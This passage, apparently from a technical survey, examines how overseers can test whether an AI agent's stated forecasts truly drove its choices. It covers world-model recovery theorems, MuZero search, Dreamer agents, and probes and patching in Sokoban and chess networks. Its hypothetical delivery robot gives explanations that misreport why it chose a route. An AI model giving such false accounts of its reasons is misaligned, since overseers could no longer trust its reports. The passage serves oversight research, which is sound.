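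Such close agreement shows that the predictors account well for the agent's values along the paths it took. It is weaker evidence about choices, because a small error in value can reverse the ranking of two actions with similar values. In a simpler grid world, Alabdulkarim and colleagues compared actions directly. The combined predictors favoured the action the agent chose in 72% of cases, or 76% when a trained classifier combined them. Agreement rose to 83% where at least one influence was strong. None of these figures measures whether the agent used the predictors, since it would have acted the same way without them.

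### Values computed from predictions

An engineer can secure use by making the agent calculate its values from its predictions. Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, start from the objection that separate predictions cannot soundly explain a preference, because the agent may not consider them. In their design, one network predicts a list of features of the future that people can understand, such as energy use or whether a spacecraft will land safely. A second network, the combining function C, turns those predictions into a value:

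Q(s, a) = C(F₁(s, a), …, Fₙ(s, a)).

Each F predicts how much of a feature will accumulate if the agent takes action *a* and then follows its own policy, so Lin and colleagues call it a self-prediction. The value network receives no information about the situation or the action except these predictions.

The misreport robot, for example, scored route A at 0.75 and route B at 0.70 after battery penalties. If C subtracts each penalty from the predicted chance of punctuality, A does 0.10 worse than B on punctuality but 0.15 better on battery use, which gives A its 0.05 lead. An explanation drawn from these figures would give battery use as the reason A scored higher.

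An overseer can also overwrite one prediction at a time, such as B's punctuality or battery use, and see whether the robot switches routes. The overseer doesn't have to alter a corridor or the robot's information about its battery, so the change cannot affect anything else the robot sees.

In a weighted sum, each prediction's contribution to a preference is its weight multiplied by the difference in that prediction between the two actions. A neural network's response to one prediction can depend on the others, so Lin and colleagues use integrated gradients. This method averages C's sensitivity to each prediction along a straight line from the rejected action's predictions to the chosen action's. Multiplying each average by the difference in that prediction gives contributions that add up to the exact gap between the two actions' values. Lin and colleagues call an explanation "sound" if its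 contributions add up to this gap.

To shorten a long explanation, they report the smallest set of favourable contributions that outweighs all the unfavourable ones. For the robot, the battery's 0.15 is enough because it exceeds the 0.10 that A loses on punctuality. This differs slightly from the guaranteed-outcome test because, if C is nonlinear, a prediction can receive a large share of the gap even though equalising it between the actions would leave the choice unchanged. To find out what would have changed the choice, an overseer should replace the prediction and recalculate the value.

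Training such an agent is circular, because the predictions depend on the policy, the policy on the values, and the values on the predictions. Lin and colleagues prove that, in a version that uses tables, the agent's policy becomes optimal and its predictions become arbitrarily accurate. The proof requires that the features be informative enough to represent the values, and that the agent learn from a fixed copy of its tables for long enough before refreshing the copy. The neural version has no such guarantee, but it performed well over ten training runs in each of three environments. It did as well as ordinary deep Q-learning at landing a simulated spacecraft and balancing a pole on a cart. In Tug of War, a strategy game that Lin and colleagues built, an agent with 17 features won nearly all its games against the opponent it had trained with.

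The explanations also exposed mistakes. In one pole-balancing test, the cart was close to the right-hand edge and the agent sensibly pushed it left, mainly because it predicted danger at the edge. When Lin and colleagues placed the cart close to the left-hand edge instead, the agent still pushed left. The explanation showed that its predictions about the pole's angle had outweighed those about the edge. In Tug of War, the agent lost a game after spending almost nothing on defending its lower base. It had predicted that another available action would defend the base, but it gave more weight to its prediction of damage to the enemy's upper base. Lin and colleagues suggest that it had never lost to such an attack in training. An overseer who checked only whether the agent foresaw the danger would have missed the fault, because the agent's prediction was correct but it gave that prediction too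 little weight.

The design requires people to choose the features in advance, so if no feature represents harm to bystanders, no explanation will mention it. The name of a feature can also mislead. C might learn to penalise predicted battery use because long routes that use a lot of battery happen to pass a crowded loading bay. The battery forecast would then drive C's choice of route, but "I wanted to save battery" would be a poor explanation of why the forecast mattered.

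### Inferring a model from choices

Both methods require access to the agent during training. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) proves that an observer can sometimes recover a world model after training, from the agent's choices alone. The agent can have any design and training, but it must be able to pursue many different goals on request.

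Their theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent observes it fully, and that the probabilities of moving between states do not change over time. The agent must have at least two actions, choose without randomness, and be able to reach any state from any other. That last condition excludes permanent damage, such as a robot falling down a lift shaft, although an overseer may care most about forecasts of such events.

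The remaining assumption is that the agent is competent. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the length of that sequence. For every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The failure rate δ is 0 for a perfect agent.

To recover a probability, the observer gives the agent an either-or goal that works like a choice between two bets. Suppose the observer wants the probability that corridor B is clear when the robot enters it. The robot will enter B 20 times, returning to the entrance after each attempt. It can achieve its goal in either of two ways:

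- turn left first, and then find the corridor clear at most k times
- turn right first, and then find it clear more than k times

The first turn commits the robot to one bet, which reveals the bet its policy treats as more likely to succeed. If the true probability is 0.3, the chance of at most 5 clear attempts is about 42%, so a perfect agent turns right when k is 5. The chance of at most 6 is about 61%, so the agent turns left when k is 6. Switching at 6 out of 20 gives an estimate of 0.3. An agent with a failure rate of 0.3 could switch at 5 instead, because the two bets are nearly equal there, and the estimate would be 0.25. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result produces a complete world model.

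Richens and colleagues prove that the error of each estimate is no larger than

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where P is the true probability. Making N attempts requires a goal of depth 2N + 1. If P is 0.5 and the agent never falls short of the best possible performance, the bound is √(0.5/50) = 0.10 at depth 51, which corresponds to 25 attempts. At depth 201, or 100 attempts, it is √(0.5/200) = 0.05. Halving the error thus takes about four times the depth. With a failure rate of 0.5, the bound at depth 201 rises to only about 0.07.

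Predictions of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.01, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 201 is also about 0.01, so the procedure might not distinguish a one-in-a-hundred risk from no risk. Richens and colleagues point out that an imperfect or short-sighted agent need not have learned such unlikely transitions at all.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They gave the agents between 500 and 10,000 steps of experience and queried them with goals of varying maximum depth. When the maximum depth was 50, the average error fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption about competence. However, these agents already learned explicit models and planned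 with them. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment shows that it can reconstruct a model from behaviour, but not that it works on an agent trained without an explicit model.

### Short-sighted, randomised and partly sighted agents

The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also consider a myopic agent, which is competent only at goals it must achieve immediately after its first action. They prove that the choices of even an optimal myopic agent put no bounds on any individual probability, because the agent needs to know only which action is most likely to achieve the goal. It would prefer route A to route B whether their chances of success were 0.8 and 0.3 or 0.02 and 0.01, so its choice shows only that A is more likely to succeed.

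Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes two of the original assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of exactly one half could toss a coin between the two bets every time, which would reveal nothing. Below that rate, the agent has to favour the better bet when the difference between the two is large enough. The guarantee is weaker than for a deterministic agent. For P = 0.5, depth 201 and no failures, the bound is about 0.07 instead of 0.05.

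The other extension covers agents that cannot fully observe their surroundings. Its conclusion is that even an agent to which every state looks the same must have policies that reveal the environment's probabilities. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof require almost no navigation. With no time limit, an agent can move at random until it has entered the corridor often enough, and only its first action has to be well chosen. A penalty for taking too long could therefore invalidate the result. The agent may even achieve the goal without being able to tell that it has.

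The proof also relies on goals about the real state of the environment, such as whether the corridor is clear. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, and every state produced the same observation, the best policy would not depend on the environment's probabilities, so no model could be recovered from the agent's choices. This is a serious restriction for a robot trained on goals about what its camera shows.

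Cifuentes also shows that a deterministic agent doesn't need to be competent at such complicated goals. The goal "at most 6 clear attempts out of 20" covers a huge number of possible sequences, so he replaces it with a choice between two specific sequences, such as three clear attempts in a row or eight blocked ones. By varying the two lengths, an observer can still estimate the probability, with an error that shrinks faster as the depth increases.

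### Why the two theorems do not conflict

Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can recover an agent's expectations after training, while Richens and colleagues recover a whole world model from an agent they did not train. The results are compatible because the observer has different evidence in each case. In the impossibility argument, the observer has only a single value, learned for one set of rewards. In the recovery procedure, the observer queries a policy that accepts new goals many times, and each response rules out some of the probabilities that were consistent with the earlier responses.

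In the two-move example, a tie leaves the observer unable to tell which future the agent expects. A near-tie is useful in the recovery procedure, where the observer looks for the point at which two bets are almost equally good because that point reveals the probability.

The stronger claim by Yau and colleagues, that no after-the-fact method can succeed, therefore fails for a sufficiently competent agent that accepts goals. Once an observer has a world model, running the agent's policy through it produces the future states that Yau and colleagues wanted to recover. But the claim is still nearly true of the delivery robot in its original form, because the robot learned one set of values for one delivery task and has no input through which anyone could offer it a bet on corridor B.

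### A model that the agent may never consult

Richens and colleagues state that their theorem proves that a world model exists in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it, for example to plan. A robot's entire policy could be a table that lists an action for every goal and every history. For the either-or goals about corridor B, the table lists "turn right" for every k up to 5 and "turn left" from 6 onwards. An observer can calculate 0.3 from these entries, but the table doesn't contain that number and the robot never calculates it. When the robot makes a delivery, it looks up a different entry.

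The policy determines the model in the sense that someone could work out the model from it, as they might work out a shopkeeper's budget from a list of past purchases. To test whether the robot uses the forecast, however, an overseer would have to change the forecast and keep the rest of the robot the same, and the table contains no separate forecast to change. The overseer could alter the entries about bets until they implied a forecast of 0.9, and the robot would still take route A on its deliveries.

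The recovered model is also a poor test of whether an agent's stated forecast drove its action. The theorem assumes that the agent performs well in the real environment, so the procedure estimates the real probabilities. The overseer needs the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Richens and colleagues offer a variant that recovers these subjective probabilities with the same procedure, assuming that the agent has a world model and acts almost as well as possible according to it. But assuming that the agent's choices follow its model comes close to assuming what the overseer wants to test.

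In the floor-marking example, a robot that avoids red markings and a robot that avoids B because of a forecast of 0.3 can have identical policies as long as the red marking stays at the entrance to B. They could also place identical bets about the corridor. An overseer using only those policies cannot tell the robots apart, however many goals are tested. Repainting the floor might distinguish them, but the theorem assumes a fixed environment. Otherwise the overseer has to look inside the robot. This could mean using a probe to search a network's activity for a forecast. In an agent such as MuZero, which plans with a learned model, it could mean examining the component that produces the forecast.

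## Imagined futures in agents that plan with a learned model

Some agents run a world model before every action, so an engineer can record what they predicted. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known of these agents. MuZero reached superhuman strength at three board games without access to their rules and set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari video games. If the delivery robot had this design, its log would list the futures it examined for each route and the score it predicted for each. The overseer would still have to find out what those futures represent and whether they determined the robot's choice of route.

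### From observation to action

MuZero combines three neural networks with a search:

1. The representation network turns recent observations into a hidden state, which is an array of numbers.
2. The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. Applying it repeatedly rolls the model forward.
3. The prediction network takes a hidden state and outputs a value and a probability for each possible next action. These probabilities are the policy prior, the network's recommendation before any search.
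4. The search runs many simulations. Each one starts from the present hidden state, follows a path through actions already explored, and adds one new hidden state at the end. It then passes the predicted rewards and the final value back along the path. This updates the average value Q of each action on the path and adds 1 to its visit count N.
5. The agent picks its real action at random, with probabilities proportional to the visit counts. Raising the counts to a power first makes it favour the most-visited action more strongly.

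Schrittwieser and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games. During training, they rolled the model forward five steps along the actions the agent had taken. They adjusted all three networks together to bring predicted rewards and values closer to the observed results, and the policy prior closer to the visit counts from the search. The prior is therefore a tendency learned from the agent's earlier searches.

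The original dynamics network is deterministic and predicts a single next hidden state for each action, so it can't represent a clear corridor B and a blocked one as two possible futures. If the robot's only reward is 1 for arriving on time, the predicted value of B can still be 0.3. The overseer can compare that value with a stated 0.3 chance of arriving on time. The claim "A cart would have blocked my way" is harder to check, because the model outputs nothing about carts.

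### Why a hidden state need not show the future

MuZero's training requires correct rewards, values and policies, but does not require the hidden state to contain enough information to reconstruct an image. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define what such a model has to get right. Their definition uses the Bellman update, which calculates the value of a situation from the next reward and the value of what follows:

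T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γ v(S′)].

Here the policy π supplies the action A, the model supplies the reward r and the next state S′, v assigns each state a value, and γ is the discount. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions v if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

This definition covers the two accounts of corridor B in the previous section, one with a 30% chance of a clear corridor and the other with a 60% chance of a slow cart. Both give the corridor a value of 0.3, so planning with either leads to the same choice. MuZero is even less constrained because it learns its own hidden states, so the state it uses for the corridor need not correspond to any real condition, as long as its value is 0.3.

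Adding functions narrows the choice of models. Suppose the robot also has to predict how often it will meet a cart, using a second function that is 1 for a cart and 0 otherwise. The first model gives 0 for this function and the second gives 0.6. Since the probabilities of a clear corridor, a cart and a blockage must add up to 1, the two functions together determine all three. Grimm and colleagues prove more generally that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the class of equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left. An agent that learns a single task is far from that limit. Their follow-up, *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), notes that value-equivalent models can leave out aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. Such a model could omit tyre marks on the floor if they didn't affect the reward, whereas the belief map of Yau and colleagues would still include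 them.

The overseer cannot solve this problem by comparing hidden states directly. In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) encoded a series of real observations and compared the encodings with the hidden states MuZero produced by rolling its model forward from the first observation. Across experiments, the two paths repeatedly occupied completely different regions of the hidden space. MuZero's training does not require the paths to match, so a gap between them is not in itself evidence of a bad forecast.

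### When habit outweighs the forecast

At each step of a simulation, MuZero follows the action with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √(ΣN) / (1 + N(a)).

P(a) is the policy prior, N(a) is the action's visit count, and ΣN is the total visit count for all actions. The factor c is 1.25 plus a term that grows slowly, reaching 0.04 after 800 simulations. MuZero first rescales the values so that the lowest in the search tree becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

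Suppose the robot has a strong habit of taking route A, with a prior of 0.9 against 0.1 for B, but its model predicts more from B. The rescaled values are 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. After nine simulations, A has eight visits and B has one:

- A scores 0.5 + 1.25 × 0.9 × 3/9 = 0.875.
- B scores 0.6 + 1.25 × 0.1 × 3/2 = 0.7875.

The next simulation therefore goes to A, the route with the worse forecast. If the values stay the same, the following three simulations also go to A. By then A's score has fallen to 0.812 and B's has risen to 0.825, so B gets its second visit. After 50 simulations, the number MuZero used in Atari, A has 41 visits and B has 9. The robot will probably take A, and it would be false for it to say "I expected A to turn out better."

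Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, explain what changes with more search. They show that the visit counts approximate a compromise between choosing the highest values and staying close to the prior. The weight on the prior is

λ = c√N / (|A| + N),

where N is now the number of simulations and |A| the number of actions. This weight shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N. In the robot's case, B's share of the visits rises from 18% after 50 simulations to half after about 400 and 63% after 800. Put another way, B needs a predicted lead of about 0.27 to overcome the habit in a search of 50 simulations, 0.10 in one of 400, and 0.07 in one of 800.

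These figures are calculated with the two predicted values fixed. In a real search, the values change as the simulations reach further ahead, so a longer search helps only if the model's more distant predictions are accurate.

### Forecasts about the route not taken

"B would have made me late" is a forecast about an action the robot seldom takes, and MuZero's model is least accurate about such actions. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart), 30 on Lunar Lander and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They fed sequences of actions to each agent's model and compared the total reward it predicted with the total those actions earned.

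For the agent's own behaviour, predictions a step or two ahead were almost perfect, but the errors grew steadily over the 5 or 10 steps tested. Next, He and colleagues tried every possible sequence of four actions, or eight in Cart Pole, and ranked them by how likely the agent was to choose them. The errors were larger for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also inaccurate for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

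To see what this did to planning, He and colleagues replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities, so that the search explored freely. They also removed the value network from the search to isolate the model's contribution. With the learned model, free search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and it did much worse in Cart Pole than it did with a perfect model. Although the prior can override a good forecast, restoring it helped, partly because it kept the search among familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

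Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) examined MuZero's imagined futures in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*. They trained MuZero on Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games, with an added decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into images. The decoder did not greatly change how well the agents played. In the board games, the decoded futures were accurate for a few steps and blurred by the twentieth. In the Atari games, errors in small moving objects appeared much sooner.

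One decoded search tree from Gomoku contained impossible futures, such as a stone on an occupied point and moves made after Black had won. The decoded images of these futures were blurred, but the predicted values were still right. Across 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten steps past the end of play. An overseer who judged that search by its images would have underestimated the accuracy of its forecasts.

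An object's absence from a decoded picture of the future is weak evidence that the agent failed to foresee it. In Breakout, the decoder failed to show the ball even when it decoded the present moment rather than a predicted one. The agent still scored about 359 points a game, which would be hard to do without information about the ball, so its hidden state probably held information that the picture left out.

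### How much search adds at the moment of choice

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much search contributes to MuZero's performance on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots and 9x9 Go. They scored an untrained agent as 0% and the full system as 100%. A version that looked only one step ahead in training and never searched when tested had a median score of 46.7%. Full search throughout training raised the median to 90.3%, with the agent still acting on its prior alone when tested. Searching during the test added the rest, but only 9x9 Go and Acrobot, a pendulum-swinging task, benefited strongly from it.

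Schrittwieser and colleagues had found a similar difference between Go and Atari. In Go, MuZero kept improving with searches up to a hundred times longer than those used in training. In Atari, it played well with a single simulation, which means following the prior, and stopped improving at around 100 simulations.

Throughout training, He and colleagues' agents did substantially better when they searched at the moment of choice than when they used the prior alone, in all three environments. Hamrick and colleagues found less benefit from this search. Part of the difference may be timing, since a new search can add less once the prior has finished copying good searches. The benefit need not come from the model's forecasts. When He and colleagues took the value network out of the search, planning with the learned model improved on the prior only modestly in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and not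 at all in Breakout. They suspect that the model mainly gives MuZero a richer way to represent values and policies.

Guei et al. instead argue that planning corrects the model's errors, because a search averages many predictions and overestimates cancel underestimates. Their measurements support this best in Go, where averaging reduced the error considerably. In Gomoku the error levelled off, and in Pong averaging made no significant difference, so the cancellation seems to depend on the game. Searches of thousands of simulations also improved play in Go and Gomoku but harmed it in Breakout and Ms. Pacman. Their mathematical argument assumes that the average error tends to zero. He et al. also averaged errors over the agent's likely action sequences, and found that the averages still grew as the model predicted further ahead, though they measured predicted rewards rather than predicted values.

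A perfect model would not remove the problem. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained agents the real simulator and a search that tried every action regardless of the prior, and performance collapsed. The value function was the only learned component left in that search, and it was evidently unreliable for actions the agents rarely took. If the robot's forecast for B is wrong, the error may come from its model of the corridor or from its estimate of how bad a late delivery would be.

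An overseer cannot tell from these averages whether search determined a particular action. A search that adds little to the total score may still change one decision in twenty, and the robot's explanation could be about one of those decisions.

### Agents that imagine only in training

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds in Minecraft from scratch, without human examples. Its world model predicts future states and rewards, and has a decoder that can display them. DreamerV3 looks ahead only during training, when the world model generates short imagined rollouts and a separate network, the actor, learns from them which actions lead to reward. When the trained agent acts, the actor picks an action without generating any rollouts.

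An engineer could delete the parts of a trained DreamerV3 agent that predict future states and rewards, and the agent would act exactly as before. It still needs the parts that summarise what it has seen so far, because the actor takes that summary as its input. Since the summary also had to support predictions during training, it may contain information about what is likely to happen. But a robot of this kind does not run a rollout of corridor B before it turns towards A. It resembles the habitual robot described earlier, except that it learned from imagined trips instead of real ones. The agent that Singh and colleagues explained to users was a modified DreamerV3, so it also chose its actions without running a rollout.

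A rollout made afterwards may not resemble the ones that shaped the policy. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained new policies from scratch inside the final world models of five agents that learn in this way. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, STORM had scored 18.7, but the new policy trained inside its world model scored −21. DreamerV3's score fell from −5.5 to −20.9, and its new policies also did worse in 23 of 26 Atari games. Each result comes from a single training run per agent, but the new policies did worse in most games for all four agents that Lu and colleagues tested beyond Pong.

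Lu and colleagues found that the imagined game looked consistent when the agent's own policy controlled it, but balls vanished or changed direction for no reason when an independent player did. An overseer who asks what would have happened on route B also steers the model away from its usual path. Singh and colleagues report that world models of this kind tend to forget transitions that the policy does not need.

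Lu and colleagues suggest that the model may give the agent extra practice close to its current behaviour, while new experience keeps correcting the model. To test this, they stopped updating the model partway through training while the policy kept learning. The agents DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, but one of the others did not, so the suggestion explains only part of the gap.

Lu and colleagues improved four of the five world models by penalising errors in the few pixels around the ball. In *world2vec*, Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues (2026) also observe that a world model can support good control without capturing the real dynamics. Their model, trained without reward information, reproduces the true system over long periods, which would give an overseer more accurate forecasts. But if an engineer adds such a model to a finished robot, the model's forecasts are no more the robot's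 own than those of a simulator trained on warehouse logs.

### Checks on a logged rollout

The agents in these studies did not explain their choices, but the methods can be turned into four checks on an agent that does. Only the last check is easy to apply to Dreamer-type agents.

| Check | What it tests | With a Dreamer-type agent |
|---|---|---|
| Replay the logged search | match | no search to replay |
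| Remove or shrink the search | use of the search as a whole | no search to remove |
| Alter one predicted reward and search again | use of that forecast | no effect without retraining |
| Compare decoded futures with real ones | accuracy | possible with the built-in decoder |

The overseer needs the original network weights, observation, settings and random seed to replay a search. If the replay produces the same visit counts, the log is genuine, and the overseer can compare the log's predicted values with the robot's statement. How the log relates to the action depends on the version of MuZero. A variant called Gumbel MuZero chooses an action by combining the prior, the predicted value and a random number. *MiniZero* (2023) explains that this variant does not choose by visit counts, so an overseer who looked for the most-visited action could misread its choice.

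Shrinking the search to one simulation leaves only the prior. If the robot then switches from A to B, the search had led it to choose A, although any of the forecasts in the search could be the reason. If the robot still takes A, the result is ambiguous, because the prior and the forecasts may each have been enough to produce that choice. The overseer can separate them by keeping the predicted values and making the priors equal. In the example with values of 0.5 and 0.6, B then gets 32 of the 50 visits instead of 9, which shows that the prior had kept the robot on A. The values should come from the original log, since a new search with equal priors would explore futures that the model predicts badly.

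Altering one prediction is the closest of the four to the guaranteed-outcome test. Suppose the robot's model gives A a 0.8 chance of being on time and B 0.3, the search uses these figures without rescaling, and the priors are again 0.9 and 0.1. The overseer raises B's figure to 1 and runs 50 simulations. B's visits rise from 1 to about 18, but A still has the most. The forecast had a large effect on the visit counts, but habit outweighed even a certainty of arriving on time. An overseer who looked only at the most-visited route would wrongly conclude that the forecast had no effect. With 800 simulations, raising B's figure to about 0.87 would be enough to bring it level with A.

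This check has to change the forecast wherever it is stored. If the search stops before the robot reaches its destination, the predicted lateness is stored in the value at the end of the path, so changing the rewards along the way won't change it. When MuZero rescales its values, a new highest or lowest value also shifts the scores of every other action, so the overseer should record those scores too.

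In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) studied the world model of an agent called IRIS. Zhang found directions in the model's internal activity that corresponded to the positions of the ball and paddle in Breakout, and pushed the activity along them. Larger pushes changed the model's predictions more, with correlations of 0.96 or above. Larger pushes in arbitrary directions might do the same, so this is only moderate evidence that the model relies on those positions to predict. The experiment doesn't show that the agent's policy relies on the predictions, because Zhang measured the model's output and not the agent's actions.

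For the last check, the overseer rolls the model forward along the actions the robot took and compares the decoded images with what the robot's camera recorded. If the model has no decoder, the overseer can compare predicted rewards with real ones, as He and colleagues did. Both comparisons test only predictions about route A, which the robot took. The explanation was about route B, so to test it someone has to send the robot down B on enough mornings to estimate a probability, or run the trip in a reliable simulator.

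For a Dreamer-type agent, an overseer can test whether a forecast shaped the habit by training two new policies, one inside the original world model and one inside a copy in which corridor B is always clear. The overseer has to compare these policies with each other rather than with the robot, because the results of Lu and colleagues suggest that both may perform far worse than the robot, and this gap alone could explain any difference in behavior from the robot.

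## Reading a prediction inside a network and stating it honestly

A robot without a separate world model may still make forecasts. Suppose a single trained network takes the delivery robot's camera image and outputs a route. Its activations, the numbers it computes in between, may contain a forecast that a delivery by route B would be late. An overseer then has to test whether someone can read the forecast from the activations, whether the network uses it to choose a route, and whether the robot reports it honestly.

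### What a probe shows

A probe is a small model trained to read one piece of information from a network's activations. The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates a score for each possible answer *k*:

score_k = w_k · g,

where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights that the probe learns. To look for a forecast about route B, an engineer could send the robot down B several thousand times. The engineer would record the activations before each trip, note whether the robot arrived late, and train a probe to predict lateness from the activations. If the probe does well on new trips, the activations contain information about lateness.

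The robot could still have no forecast. If the camera image shows a cart, the activations will contain information about the cart, and the probe itself may learn that carts cause delays. Researchers therefore train a comparison probe on the raw image, or on the activations of a network with random weights. If the comparison probe does much worse, the trained network must have computed much of what the original probe uses to predict delays.

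The choice of labels also matters, because a probe trained on real arrival times may combine the network's activations into a better forecast than any the network makes. If the robot wrongly expects B to be slow, such a probe could correctly predict that B won't be slow and miss the robot's mistake.

Even a probe that finds the robot's real forecast doesn't show that the forecast affects the route. The network might use the forecast only to set the robot's speed, or might not use it at all, as with the grid-world agents whose information did not affect their actions. To test this, an experimenter has to change the activations and watch what the robot does. One option is to add the probe's weights w_k to the activations, which raises the probe's score for answer *k*.

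This change may affect more than the forecast. If corridors with red markings are usually slow, the probe's weights may partly reflect the markings. The floor-marking robot would then respond to the change even though no forecast guides its choice.

### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, used probes and interventions to study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make a level unsolvable. The agent learned by trial and error and had no separate world model. Its network keeps a grid of activations that lines up with the squares of the board, and updates the grid three times before each move.

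For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it and which way. The labels came from what the agent did in the rest of the game. Each probe used only the 32 activations at one square in one layer, yet it did far better than probes trained on the board itself. The decoded directions usually joined up into paths for the agent and routes for the boxes. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded directions predicted its later behaviour better, as one would expect if it was still working on its plan.

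They then built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for one box. The agent normally took the short route. To change its plan, they added the probe's "never" weights to the squares on the short route and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

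Changing the network this way succeeded in 90% to 99% of the levels about the agent's path, depending on which of the three layers was changed. For box routes, the rates were 56%, 73% and 81% in the first, second and third layers. As a control, they added random weights of similar size. These succeeded in about 30% of the path levels on average, though the rate varied greatly between sets, and in 32%, 31% and 4% of the box levels. The evidence is therefore strongest for the agent's path and weakest for box routes in the first layer, where the gap between trained and random weights was smallest.

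These results show that the agent's plan guides its moves. They are weaker evidence that a forecast of consequences led it to choose that plan. The "never" weights change what the agent is going to do, not what it expects to happen if it does something else. To test "B would have made me late", an overseer would have to change the robot's forecast for B and let the robot revise its own plan. Bush and colleagues show cases where the agent seems to form a short route, find it impossible and replace it with a longer one. These cases suggest that the agent evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues present them as qualitative evidence.

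### Look-ahead in a chess network

Earlier evidence came from Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search and tested whether the network looked ahead without it. They used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn captures it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so the rook's move is the third.

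Their probe identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The choice of puzzles made high accuracy easier to achieve, because each puzzle has one best line of play and the network had found its first move.

To test whether the network used the prediction, Jenner and colleagues altered one detail of the board, such as a single piece, in a way that substantially changed the network's output but hardly affected the weaker version. In a technique called activation patching, they ran the network on the altered board, copied the activations from one square, and inserted them into a run on the original board. When they patched the square where the third move would land, the log odds of the correct *first* move fell by 1.88 on average. (The log odds of a move with probability p are the logarithm of p/(1 − p).) A fall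 of that size would take a move from 50% to 13%. As a control, they excluded three squares (the altered one and the landing squares of the first and third moves) and took the largest effect from patching any of the other 61, which averaged 0.55.

Jenner and colleagues also made a much smaller intervention. Leela's network is a transformer, which passes information between squares through components called attention heads. In one head, they set to zero the single number that controlled how much information passed from the third move's landing square to the first's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting all the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

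This is good evidence that information about a future move affects the present one. But Jenner and colleagues tested only one line of play, so they did not show that the network compares the consequences of different moves. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), a follow-up, reports signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move and some evidence that the network considers several branches.

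### When the network works out the answer and plays something else

A forecast can affect a network's output without deciding it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found examples in the same chess network. They passed the activations from each layer directly to the part of the network that selects moves, to see what the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, which they call "forgotten puzzles", an intermediate layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not.

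They repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles and found that the look-ahead worked much as before. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, and patching its landing square still had an unusually large effect. In one example, setting the single attention number to zero cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8% to 1.0%. The look-ahead had therefore made the correct move more likely, but not by enough for the network to choose it.

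The network also estimates who will win from a given position. In 97% of forgotten puzzles, it estimated a better chance of winning after the correct move than after the move it chose. The explanation "I expected this move to give me a better chance" would have contradicted those estimates. But the estimates come from running the network on each resulting position, so it did not have them when it chose.

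Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, because the correct moves were often sacrifices and the moves it chose were usually quiet. They shifted the activations in a late layer to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Random shifts helped much less. In a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the same shift gained 519 solutions and lost 129. Some of the gains came from puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the shift did more than restore forgotten answers. It may also have favoured bold moves, which tend to be correct in puzzles.

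An overseer who finds that a forecast has some effect on the delivery robot's network still has to show that changing the forecast changes the route, because habit can outweigh the forecast, as it did in the MuZero example.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

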